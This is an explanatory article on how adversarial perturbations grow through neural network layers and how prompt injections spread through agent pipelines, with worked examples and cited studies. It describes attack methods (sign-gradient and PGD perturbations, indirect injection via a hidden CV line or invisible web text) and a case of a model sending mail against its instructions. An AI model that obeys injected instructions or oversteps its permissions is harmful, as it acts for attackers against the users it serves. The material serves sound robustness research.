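# How small input perturbations and injected instructions propagate through deep networks and agent pipelines

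## The basic terms, and what networks and agents have in common

Adversarial perturbations and prompt injections both change what an AI system does by changing its input. A perturbation is a change to an input, such as the brightness of an image's pixels, or to a value inside the system, and it is usually small by some stated measure of distance. A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material a language model will process, so that the model treats it as an instruction. Much of the work on perturbations concerns image classifiers, while prompt injection matters most for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model can search the web, open files or send messages. In both cases the disturbance passes through several stages before it affects what the system does, either the layers of a network or a series of model calls and tools, and it can change considerably along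 the way.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes too faint to notice could make image classifiers give the wrong label, and named the altered images adversarial examples. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker, without interacting with the model directly, puts instructions where the model will later retrieve them.

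### Layers

A neural network is a function made of simpler functions, its layers. The network gives its input x to the first layer, gives the result to the second, and so on to the last:

f(x) = f_L( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … )

A network with L layers is written f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1, which means that f_1 is applied first and f_L last. The numbers that one layer passes to the next are called activations. A typical layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero. The result is max(0, Wx + b). Training sets W and b, which normally stay fixed while the network is in use.

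Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Its first output is max(0, x₁ − x₂) and its second is max(0, 0.5x₁ + x₂ − 1). For the input (1, 2), the layer gives (0, 1.5). If the first input increases by 0.1, the layer gives (0, 1.55). The first output stays the same because ReLU sets it to zero in both cases, and the second increases by 0.05, half the change in the input. With other weights, an output could change by more than the input did.

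Many networks, including nearly all current language models, also have residual connections. A residual connection adds the input x of a layer, or of a small block of layers, to its output g(x), so the next stage receives x + g(x) instead of g(x) alone. A disturbance in x therefore usually reaches the next stage even where g would have removed it.

The last layer of a classifier produces a score, called a logit, for each possible label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest logit. The gap between the two highest logits is the logit margin. The label changes only when a disturbance closes that gap, so a disturbance can reach the final layer and the network can still give the right label.

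### The size of a change

A norm measures how small a change is by turning the list of changes to individual entries into a single number. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single entry.

Two changes to an image can have similar L2 norms but very different L-infinity norms. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Shifting every pixel by 0.06 adds a faint haze. The L-infinity norm of this change is 0.06 and its L2 norm is 0.06 × √784, or 1.68. Turning three black pixels white adds three bright specks. The L2 norm of that change is √3, about 1.73, but its L-infinity norm is 1. A claim that a network withstands changes "up to 0.1" therefore means little unless it specifies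 the norm.

An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation chosen to make a model give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) expresses this with a norm: for a natural input x, there is an altered input x̃ that the model gets wrong even though ‖x − x̃‖ is very small. Szegedy and colleagues treated the search for such an input as a minimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they sought the change r with the smallest L2 norm such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution, and the resulting perturbations were still small.

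The word "chosen" matters in that definition because a network can tolerate a large change in most directions and still fail on a much smaller one in a direction that somebody has searched for. Szegedy and colleagues found that an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel was enough to reduce one small digit classifier's accuracy on its training images to zero. (Their distortion is the L2 norm divided by √784, so 0.058 corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.6.) Random noise of 0.1, about 1.7 times as large, caused no errors in the same network. An average distortion of about 0.0065 was enough to make AlexNet, a photograph classifier, label pictures it had classified correctly as "ostrich".

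### Language models, agents and pipelines

A language model is also a stack of layers, but its input is text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The layers process these lists together and output one logit for each token in the model's vocabulary. The software uses the logits to pick the next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes many runs, and each run's input includes the tokens that earlier runs produced.

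The context is all the text a model reads in one call: the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents, and any results from tools. The context window limits its length. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its coding agent, defines this window as the largest number of tokens a model can use in one call, counting both input and output.

Willison (2025), a software developer who had once collected 211 definitions of "agent", settled on a short one in the post *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The model receives the request and produces a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that specifies an action, here fetching the contents of the inbox. The program around the model, often called the harness, carries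 out the call and adds the result, called the tool output, to the context. The harness then calls the model again with both the user's request and the emails in the context. The model may write the summary or produce another tool call. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches some limit.

Everything an agent fetches normally stays in its context, and Willison describes these earlier steps as the agent's short-term memory. OpenAI points out that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and the harness then has to keep the context from overflowing.

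Developers also connect model calls in series, so that each call works on the output of the one before it. Anthropic calls this pattern prompt chaining in its engineering guidance, and notes that the developer can add an ordinary program between two calls to check what passes. The stages can also be whole agents. One agent might read web pages and write notes, a second might draft a reply from the notes, and a third might send it. The third agent gets only the draft, not the web pages. In some of these arrangements one model sets the goal for another, which is why Willison chose not to add "set by a user" to his definition.

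### Orders and data in one stream

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect, depending on who writes the text and where. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the model's input, usually to get around the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and writes something that it will later process for somebody else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it, which harms the recruiter, who only opened an application.

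Greshake and colleagues showed that this worked on products people were using. The Bing chatbot in Microsoft Edge's sidebar could read the page on screen, and text on the page that was invisible to the user could steer it. Other routes for injected instructions include email and shared code.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) associate direct injection with user text and indirect injection with tool output. They also distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, the broader practice of persuading a model to ignore its safety rules. They count a jailbreak as an injection only if the text imitates a source with more authority than the user.

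An instruction injected through a CV resembles SQL injection, an older software problem that has largely been solved. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately so that the database cannot run the surname as a command. David C argues that language models don't allow this separation. The developer's instructions and the candidate's CV end up in the same sequence of tokens, and the model processes all of it the same way, by predicting the next token. He thinks it very possible that no one will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

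Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, made the point exact. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Let s be a task, d some data, and x a stray instruction that could go in either place. The separation score is the average, over many such triples, of

D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

where + joins two texts and D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ. A model that keeps orders and data apart should obey x in the second case and merely process it in the first, so its score is high. Now take a model that simply joins its two inputs into one text. In both cases it receives s, then x, then d. The outputs are identical and the score is zero.

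Real systems do better than that, because developers label each part of the context (system instructions, user, tool output) and train models to give the labels different weight. Zverev and colleagues built a test set of 9,160 cases to measure how well models separate instructions from data, and none of the models they tried did it well. In one case, the model must judge the mood of a sentence about a product launch, and the data ends with an unrelated question about what to call a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as text to be judged. They also give an example with no attacker, in which a model acting as an email client was told to only summarise emails and ignore requests inside them. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked for a confirmation, and the model called the function that sends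 mail.

Ye and colleagues worked with newer models. They trained a classifier to identify, from a model's internal activations, which label a token carries. The training text was the same under every label, so the classifier could learn only how the labels themselves affect the activations. They then applied it to a harmless conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85 percent as "reasoning" under the correct label, 83 percent without any labels, and 85 percent when everything was labeled as the user's words, so the style of the text outweighed the label. This result comes from one conversation in one fairly small model, but Ye and colleagues report a similar pattern elsewhere, with text in a user's style still registering mostly as user text inside a tool label. If this holds generally, a command on a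 web page can pass for the user's because it sounds like something a user would write. *ASIDE* (2025) is an attempt to build the missing boundary into the model's architecture instead of relying on labels.

### What the two have in common, and where they differ

A pipeline of agents has the same form as a network. Each of its stages, g_1 to g_n, takes the output of the one before, so the whole pipeline is g_n ∘ … ∘ g_1. The input affects the final output only through these stages, and each stage can change that effect. A layer can enlarge or shrink a perturbation, and a model call can repeat an injected instruction, reword it, act on it or leave it out. If the third of ten stages removes every trace of a disturbance, the disturbance can't affect the remaining seven.

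Removing every trace of a disturbance is hard in both systems, for a similar reason. A residual connection carries a layer's input past the layer, and an agent's context similarly carries text from one call to the next, so a web page that the model ignored on one call is still there on the next. In an agent, a disturbance can also change its own path, because a tool output can affect which tool the agent calls next, whereas a network's layers usually come in a fixed order.

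Unlike an injected instruction, a perturbation has a size that can be scaled. Halving it gives another perturbation with half the norm, and this notion of size makes it possible to prove results about every change up to a given distance. An instruction can't be scaled this way. A paraphrase may replace every token and keep the meaning, while adding the word "not" reverses it. The model does convert the injected sentence into vectors that have norms, but you can't tell from those norms whether the instruction is to write a summary or make a bank transfer.

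The harm an instruction can do depends on the permissions of the agent that follows it, and here too length matters little. David C likens a language model to a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. In his view, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. A hidden line in an email can at most spoil the summary if the agent can only summarize, but the same line can leak the contents of the inbox if the agent can also send mail. An instruction can also do more harm later in a pipeline, when an agent that is only allowed to read passes its notes to one that is allowed to act.

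## How a perturbation grows from one layer to the next

Perturbing a network's input changes the first layer's output, which is the second layer's input. Each layer can make the difference larger or smaller. Let x_l be the activations after layer l for the unperturbed input, and let δ_l be the change that the perturbation causes in them. The unperturbed input is then x_0, and the original perturbation is δ_0.

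### The product of Jacobians

The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of its derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. If J_l is the Jacobian of layer l at the point x_{l−1}, then for a small δ_{l−1}

f_l(x_{l−1} + δ_{l−1}) ≈ f_l(x_{l−1}) + J_l δ_{l−1}

The gap between the disturbed and undisturbed outputs is δ_l, so δ_l ≈ J_l δ_{l−1}. Applying this to each layer in turn gives the effect of the whole network:

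δ_L ≈ J_L J_{L−1} … J_1 δ_0

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, derive the Jacobian J_l for layers that multiply by weights and then apply an activation function such as ReLU. They get J_l = D_l W_l, where W_l is the weight matrix and D_l is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of the activation function at each unit (one entry of the layer's output). ReLU has slope 1 when a unit's weighted sum is positive and slope 0 when it is negative, so the Jacobian of a ReLU layer is its weight matrix with the rows of the inactive units set to zero.

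The small layer from the previous section has outputs max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, 0.5x₁ + x₂ − 1). At the input (1, 2) the first unit is inactive, so the Jacobian has rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 1). It maps the perturbation (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.05), which matches the direct calculation, and maps (0.1, −0.05) to (0, 0) because the two contributions to the second output cancel.

For a ReLU layer, the rule is exact until a unit switches on or off. The first unit in the example has a weighted sum of −1. Raising x₁ by 1.1 brings the sum to 0.1 and switches the unit on, so the first output rises by 0.1, although the Jacobian at (1, 2) predicts no change. With smooth activation functions, the rule is approximate everywhere, and the error shrinks roughly as the square of the perturbation's size. Balda and colleagues point out that the neglected terms may be needed when the Jacobian maps a perturbation to zero,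 because any effect then comes from them.

The Jacobians also depend on the input, because x_{l−1} determines which units are active. The same perturbation can therefore grow when added to one image and shrink when added to another.

### Why direction matters

The amplification factor of a stage is the size of a disturbance after it divided by the size before. A matrix usually has no single amplification factor, because it stretches some directions more than others. The singular value decomposition describes this precisely. For any matrix J there are perpendicular input directions v_1, v_2, … that J sends to perpendicular output directions, stretching each by a factor σ_k, called a singular value. If a perturbation δ has a component α_k along each v_k, then

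‖J δ‖ = √(α_1² σ_1² + α_2² σ_2² + …)

Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, use this formula to study image classifiers. They call a direction unstable if its singular value is above 1 and stable if below 1. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which J can multiply a vector's length.

Suppose a network has three ReLU layers with two units each and no offsets. Every weight matrix is diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first entry and halves the second. For the input (1, 1), every unit is active, so each layer's Jacobian equals its weight matrix. A second network is identical except that its middle matrix is diag(0.5, 2). The table shows how two perturbations of equal size change as they pass through each network.

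| Middle layer | Perturbation | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 0.5) | (0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| diag(2, 0.5) | (0, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| diag(0.5, 2) | (0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| diag(0.5, 2) | (0, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

In the first network, one perturbation ends up 64 times as large as the other. In the second, the middle layer shrinks exactly what the first layer stretched, and no perturbation grows by more than a factor of 2. Every layer in both networks has a spectral norm of 2, so the product of the norms is 8 for both. This product is a valid upper bound on growth, and a later section uses such bounds to prove robustness. But a network reaches the bound only if each layer's most stretched output lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most.

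The activations grow too. In the first network the input (1, 1) becomes (8, 0.125), so the perturbation of 0.8 is still a tenth of the entry it disturbs. Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure growth relative to the signal:

κ = (‖δ_L‖ / ‖x_L‖) / (‖δ_0‖ / ‖x_0‖)

For the perturbation (0.1, 0) in the first network, κ is about 1.4, much less than the raw factor of 8. This relative measure is often more useful for a classifier, because multiplying all its logits by 8 doesn't change the label.

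### Many small changes that add up

A perturbation can also have a large effect within a single layer because the layer has many inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives this as its main explanation for why adversarial examples exist. A unit computes a weighted sum w·x, and a perturbation η shifts the sum by w·η. If η can change each entry by at most ε, the shift is largest when every entry changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The shift is then εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. If m stays the same as inputs are added, the shift grows in proportion to n, while the perturbation's L-infinity norm stays at ε.

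A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs. Suppose a weighted sum of these inputs has weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and every input changes by 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, the sum moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 (about 55) times a single contribution, or about 0.017.

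The two perturbations have the same L-infinity norm, 0.031, and the same L2 norm, 1.74. They differ only in direction. The unit responds only to the part of a perturbation that lies along its weight vector, and it scales that part by its singular value, about 0.55. The chosen perturbation lies entirely along the weight vector, whereas a random one typically has only about 1/55 of its length in that direction.

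The effect of a shift of 0.96 depends on the sum it is added to. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) considers a classifier that uses the sign of w·x. Moving every entry of x by 2|w·x| / ‖w‖₁ in the right direction flips the sign of the score and keeps its size, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example ‖w‖₁ is 30.72, so reversing a score of 0.5 takes a change of about 0.033 per input, or just over 8/255. The argument therefore works only if typical scores are small compared with ‖w‖₁. If scores also grew in proportion to the number of inputs, a larger image would be no easier to push over the decision boundary. The book shows that the required change is likely to be small in high dimensions if the weights point in a random direction and the image has a moderate norm, but the weights of a trained classifier don't point in a random direction.

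Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks by proposing that they behave almost linearly, partly because their designers choose functions such as ReLU that make training easier. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the input then takes the place of w. They changed every pixel of MNIST digits by 0.25, up or down according to the sign of this gradient, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4 percent of the results. A change of 0.25 is large, but they defended it because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits.

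Training experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues support the idea that a perturbation's direction matters. Adding random changes of ±0.25 to the training images left the error rate on chosen perturbations at 86.2 percent. Training on chosen perturbations cut it to 17.9 percent, though in a larger network. Goodfellow and colleagues say random noise fails because its expected dot product with any fixed set of weights is zero. These results show that a linear approximation can find damaging perturbations, but not that near-linearity is why trained networks have so many of them. Balda and colleagues note that other researchers dispute that explanation.

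The same calculation works for the logit margin, using the margin's gradient with respect to the input, which the chain rule builds from the Jacobians of all the layers. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the largest first-order fall in the margin is ε times the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of its entries' absolute values. If the perturbation's L2 norm is limited instead, the largest fall is that limit times the gradient's L2 norm. Dividing the margin by the relevant gradient norm gives the size of the smallest perturbation that could change the label, as long as the linear approximation holds over that distance. Balda and colleagues suggest averaging this quotient over a test set to measure robustness.

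### Average growth in wide random networks

Before training, a network's weights are random, and for very wide networks one can calculate how much a perturbation grows on average. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues did this in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) using mean-field theory, which replaces an average over the many units of a layer with its expected value. They draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the previous layer. The offsets are also random, with variance σ_b².

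The calculation is short for ReLU. Let u be a small random change to the weighted sums in one layer. The change passes through the active units only, so the next layer's unit i changes by the sum of W_ij u_j over the active units j. The weights are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms vanish on average, and the expected square of this change is σ_w²/N times the sum of u_j² over the active units. About half the units are active, which makes it (σ_w²/2) × ‖u‖²/N. Adding up the N units of the next layer gives

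expected ‖change in the next layer‖² = (σ_w²/2) × ‖u‖²

The factor by which a layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs is written χ, and for ReLU it is σ_w²/2. For a general activation function φ,

χ = σ_w² × E[φ′(√q z)²]

where φ′ is the slope of φ, z is a standard normal variable, q is the mean square of the weighted sums, and E is the expected value. In terms of singular values, χ is the average of σ_k² over all the directions of a layer's Jacobian.

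After l layers, the squared distance is multiplied by χ^l. Over 50 layers, χ = 1.1 multiplies it by about 117, so the distance itself grows by a factor of about 11. With χ = 0.9, the squared distance is multiplied by about 0.005, and the distance shrinks to about 7 percent of its starting value. For ReLU, these values of χ correspond to σ_w² = 2.2 and σ_w² = 1.8, a fairly small difference in weight variance.

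Poole and colleagues call the regime with χ above 1 chaotic and the regime with χ below 1 ordered. The boundary, χ = 1, is called the edge of chaos. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) define a depth scale for the ordered regime as −1/ln χ, the number of layers over which the difference between two inputs shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7). For χ = 0.9, this is 9.5 layers. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and found that training succeeded only when the depth was not much greater than this scale. They attribute this to training signals passing backwards through the same layers and changing by the same factor χ.

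When χ is above 1, the difference between two inputs can't keep growing in networks with a bounded activation function such as tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. As the inputs move apart, the first-order rule stops applying, and their correlation settles at a level below 1. Poole and colleagues found that the correlation took about 20 layers to settle in simulated tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer.

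ReLU has no such ceiling, but the factor of 117 is misleading there too because it leaves out the signal's own growth. Singh and Sreejith (2021), in *Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights*, give a rule in which, with zero offsets, the squared length of the activations also changes by a factor of σ_w²/2 per layer, so the perturbation keeps its size relative to the signal, as in the first three-layer network above. They found no chaotic regime in ReLU networks with independent weights. Any two inputs became more strongly correlated with depth, whatever the weight variance.

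This happens even at σ_w² = 2 with zero offsets, the edge of chaos for ReLU and a common starting point for training called He initialisation. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) prove in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* that the gap between the correlation and 1 shrinks as 9π²/(2l²) when the number of layers l is large. For two inputs that start far apart, this gives a gap of roughly 0.018 at layer 50. Inputs whose gap starts far below 0.018 are almost as far apart at layer 50 as at the start, because a very small perturbation keeps its size at χ = 1.

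When layers have limited width, the average over many random networks can be very different from what happens in most of them. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) illustrates this with a layer that multiplies the squared distance by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal chances. The average over many networks stays constant, but only because of a few networks in which most of the factors are 1.1. In a typical network, the two factors occur equally often, and each pair multiplies to 0.99, so the distance slowly falls.

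Caesar calculates that in tanh networks 64 units wide and exactly at χ = 1, the typical squared distance shrinks about 14-fold over a hundred layers. The effect weakens as width increases, and at 4,096 units the same formula predicts a decrease of only about 4 percent over the same depth. The work is a single-author preprint, but the predicted rate agreed with Caesar's simulations to within 2 percent at widths of 64 and 256 over most of the range tested.

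### What the random-weight theory omits

Mean-field theory assumes that the directions one layer stretches are unrelated to those the next layer stretches. Training adjusts all the layers together, so in a trained network these directions may be related. In both three-layer networks, every layer multiplies the squared size of a perturbation by 2.125 when averaged over directions, so χ is the same throughout. Multiplying this average over three layers predicts a factor of 9.6, but the true average is about 32 in the first network, where the stretched directions line up, and 2.1 in the second, where they alternate.

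Singh and Sreejith studied dependence between the weights that feed a single unit. When these weights are anti-correlated, so that a high weight tends to come with lower ones elsewhere in the sum, a ReLU network does have a chaotic regime. It ran from σ_w² = 2 to about 2.92 in the case they simulated. They cite earlier work that found anti-correlated features in trained ReLU image networks, so this exception may apply to networks in use.

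An average over directions is also the wrong measure for a deliberately chosen perturbation. A large square matrix of independent random weights with σ_w² = 1 leaves the squared length of a vector unchanged on average, but its spectral norm is about 2, so it roughly doubles the length of some vectors. Rothauge and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations grew faster than random ones of the same size in two trained image networks. The quantity χ describes how random noise grows or shrinks in an untrained network. Measuring growth in a trained network requires computing the Jacobians or following actual perturbations through the layers.

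### Residual connections

A layer with a residual connection outputs x + g(x), where g is the branch, the part with the weights. Its Jacobian is I + J_g, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Let L_l be the Lipschitz constant of the branch in layer l, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. An input difference δ reaches the output along two paths. The connection passes on δ itself, and the branch contributes at most L_l ‖δ‖. By the triangle inequality their sum is at most (1 + L_l) ‖δ‖, and therefore

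‖δ_L‖ ≤ (1 + L_1)(1 + L_2) … (1 + L_L) ‖δ_0‖

Without the residual connections, the bound would be L_1 L_2 … L_L. The image networks that Rothauge and colleagues studied also apply ReLU after the addition, but the residual bound still holds for them because ReLU can't enlarge a difference.

The two products differ greatly when the branches are weak. If each of 50 branches has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, a network without residual connections shrinks every perturbation to almost nothing, along with most of the information in the input. With residual connections, the bound is 1.1^50, or about 117. (The earlier example with χ = 1.1 gave the same number, but for growth in squared distance.) Doubling the depth to 100 layers raises the bound to about 13,800.

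Designers can prevent this by multiplying each branch by a factor that is smaller for deeper networks. Without scaling, 50 branches that each have a Lipschitz constant of 1 give a bound of 2^50, or about 10^15. Multiplying each branch by 1/50 reduces its constant to 0.02 and the bound to 1.02^50, or about 2.7. The bound is also about 2.7 for 100 branches scaled by 1/100, because (1 + 1/n)^n approaches e as n grows and never exceeds it.

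Actual growth again depends on direction. It reaches the bound of 117 only if every branch pushes the perturbation further in its current direction. A branch that pushes at a right angle lengthens the perturbation by a factor of only √(1 + 0.1²), or half a percent, and 50 such branches lengthen it by 28 percent in total. If every branch pushes in the opposite direction, the perturbation shrinks to 0.9^50, or about half a percent, of its original size. In a wide network with independent random weights, each branch's contribution is nearly at right angles to the perturbation. Multiplying the branches by 1/√50 would then limit the average growth in squared distance to a factor of about 2.7. Multiplying them by 1/50 instead would limit growth in the distance itself to the same factor, even if every branch pushes in the perturbation's direction.

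Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, applied the mean-field analysis to random residual networks. They report that differences between inputs change exponentially with depth in ordinary tanh networks. Residual connections make this change slower than exponential, and in many cases polynomial, depending on the activation function. They also found that He initialisation is not the best choice for residual networks, because the best starting variance depends on depth. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a branch strength that is harmless in a shallow network can be far too large in a deep one.

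Hayou and colleagues found that a ReLU network without residual connections, initialized at exactly σ_w² = 2 with zero offsets, brings two inputs together at the same 1/l² rate as a simple residual ReLU network. With zero offsets, the residual network has this rate for any positive weight variance. In the trained networks that Rothauge and colleagues examined, most singular values of the residual layers were equal to 1, as one would expect if each residual branch had no effect in most directions.

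### Rounding error

Not every disturbance comes in with the input. Computers store activations with a limited number of digits and round the rest away. The number format bfloat16, for instance, which many language models use, keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a value by up to about 0.4 percent. This happens at every layer. If e_l is the rounding error in the values that layer l receives, the first-order effect on the output is

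δ_L ≈ J_L … J_1 e_1 + J_L … J_2 e_2 + … + J_L e_L

The first error passes through all the layers and the last through only one. Maheshwari and colleagues bound the total error by replacing each Jacobian with the norm of its weight matrix. For three layers with a norm of 2 and errors of equal size, the bound is 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 times the size of one error, and the first error contributes more than half of it.

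In a network of 50 layers, the bound on the total error depends heavily on the amplification factor. If every layer multiplies errors by 1.1, the bound is about 1,280 times a single rounding error. It is 50 times if the layers leave errors unchanged, and about 9 times if they multiply errors by 0.9. With a factor of 0.9, adding more layers barely changes the bound, because the early errors shrink as fast as each layer adds new ones.

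These totals assume that all the errors push the output in the same direction. Rounding errors usually have mixed signs, so they partly cancel, just as random changes to the 3,072 pixels did. If the errors are independent and the layers leave their size unchanged, the typical total over 50 layers is about √50, or 7, times a single error.

Rounding to fewer digits makes a network faster and cheaper to run, so engineers want to know how many digits it can do without. Maheshwari and colleagues use κ to estimate this, with a rule from numerical analysis that if κ is 10^k, the calculation may lose up to k decimal digits of accuracy. They measured average values of 100 and 117 for two older image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-19, which would mean a loss of about two digits. But they used perturbations designed to cause misclassification. Rounding errors are not designed to do this, so the loss from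 rounding should usually be smaller.

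## What measurements inside trained networks show

Researchers measure how a perturbation changes inside a trained network by running the clean and perturbed inputs through it, recording the activations at every layer and subtracting one set from the other. This gives δ_l directly, without the linear approximation. Because layers differ in size, δ_l must be normalized before it can be compared across layers. Some studies divide by the number of entries and others by the magnitude of the clean activations, and several findings depend on that choice.

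### Early comparisons in image classifiers

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) described an "error amplification effect" in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. A denoiser cleans an image before the classifier receives it. An ordinary denoiser leaves a little of an adversarial perturbation behind, and the remainder grows as it passes through the classifier until the label is wrong. Liao and colleagues instead trained a denoiser to minimise the difference between the classifier's outputs for the clean image and the denoised one. Their denoiser won a competition on defences at the NIPS conference.

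Rothauge and colleagues tracked adversarial perturbations and random noise of equal size through ResNet-110, a residual network with three stages of 18 blocks each, and found that the adversarial perturbations grew faster. Both kinds mostly grew in the first two stages. In the third stage, the random noise shrank, whereas the adversarial perturbations grew sharply near the end. Perturbations could grow in fewer and fewer directions during that stage, because the number of singular values above 1 was falling. But the adversarial perturbations aligned with the most stretched direction much more closely in the final block than in earlier blocks, and the random noise showed no such increase.

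Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured a sensitivity ratio for each unit: the sum of the absolute changes in its output divided by the sum of its absolute values on clean inputs. They used VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image). They attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and keeps the total perturbation within a size limit.

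Under PGD, the ratio rose from one convolutional layer to the next. Under random noise, it peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly and then climbed again. Within each layer, the ratio fell at the convolution and rose at the ReLU. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, it was 1.54 after the twelfth convolution, 20.59 after the following ReLU and 1.88 after the next convolution. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ReLU layers cause the amplification and convolutions counteract it.

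This is true only of the relative change, because ReLU can't enlarge a difference. Suppose a unit's clean values at three positions are −1, −1 and 0.1, and the perturbation raises the first and third by 0.5. In absolute values, the total change is 1 and the clean total is 2.1, so the ratio is 0.48. After ReLU, the total change is 0.5 and the clean total is 0.1, so the ratio is 5. Units whose outputs are close to zero on clean images can therefore dominate the average.

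Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, reduced the same three figures to 0.89, 4.05 and 0.66. When the pixel limit rose eightfold, from 1/255 to 8/255, the ratio after the last convolution rose about sixfold in the adversarially trained network, from 0.11 to 0.66, but less than doubled in the ordinary network, from 1.08 to 1.88. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's smaller relative increase to denoising by the intermediate layers. But the ordinary network may have had little room left for change. Two unrelated lists of normally distributed numbers with the same spread have a ratio of about 1.4, and a limit of 2/255 cut this network's accuracy from 91.1 to 20.6 percent.

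Attacks aimed at ten different labels mostly disturbed the same units in the early layers and different units in the late layers. Designers can't just switch off the most disturbed units, because the network uses them to classify clean images. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the outputs of the most sensitive 10 percent of units to about 0.7 of their normal values, accuracy on clean images collapsed. Doing the same to an equal number of other units had little effect.

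### Growth at a few transitions

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, asked whether the growth is spread evenly over the layers. For a clean input x and an altered version x′, they define the change after layer k as

d_k = ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖² / D_k

where z_k is the list of activations after layer k and D_k is its length. The growth at the next transition is

A_k = d_{k+1} / (d_k + 0.0001)

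The small constant prevents division by nearly zero. Without it, A_k would be the square of the amplification factor multiplied by D_k/D_{k+1}.

The tests covered two ResNets and two VGG networks, each on three image collections. The benign alterations were random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. The benign limit for each transition was the mean of A_k over these alterations plus three standard deviations. At least one transition exceeded its limit in 87.5 percent of attacked images, compared with 3.6 percent of benignly altered ones. In attacked images, the largest A_k made up on average 70 percent of the sum of all the A_k.

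| Images | Networks | Attacked images over a limit | Share of the largest A_k | Where it most often fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 98%, 90% | 90%, 76% | Into the logits |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 96%, 97% | 67%, 63% | Into the logits |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 83%, 84% | 60%, 51% | Into the last residual stage |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 82%, 84% | 80%, 78% | Into the last convolutional stage |
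| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 85%, 86% | 76%, 71% | Into the last residual stage |
| ImageNet | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 84%, 82% | 53%, 78% | Into the first convolutional stage |

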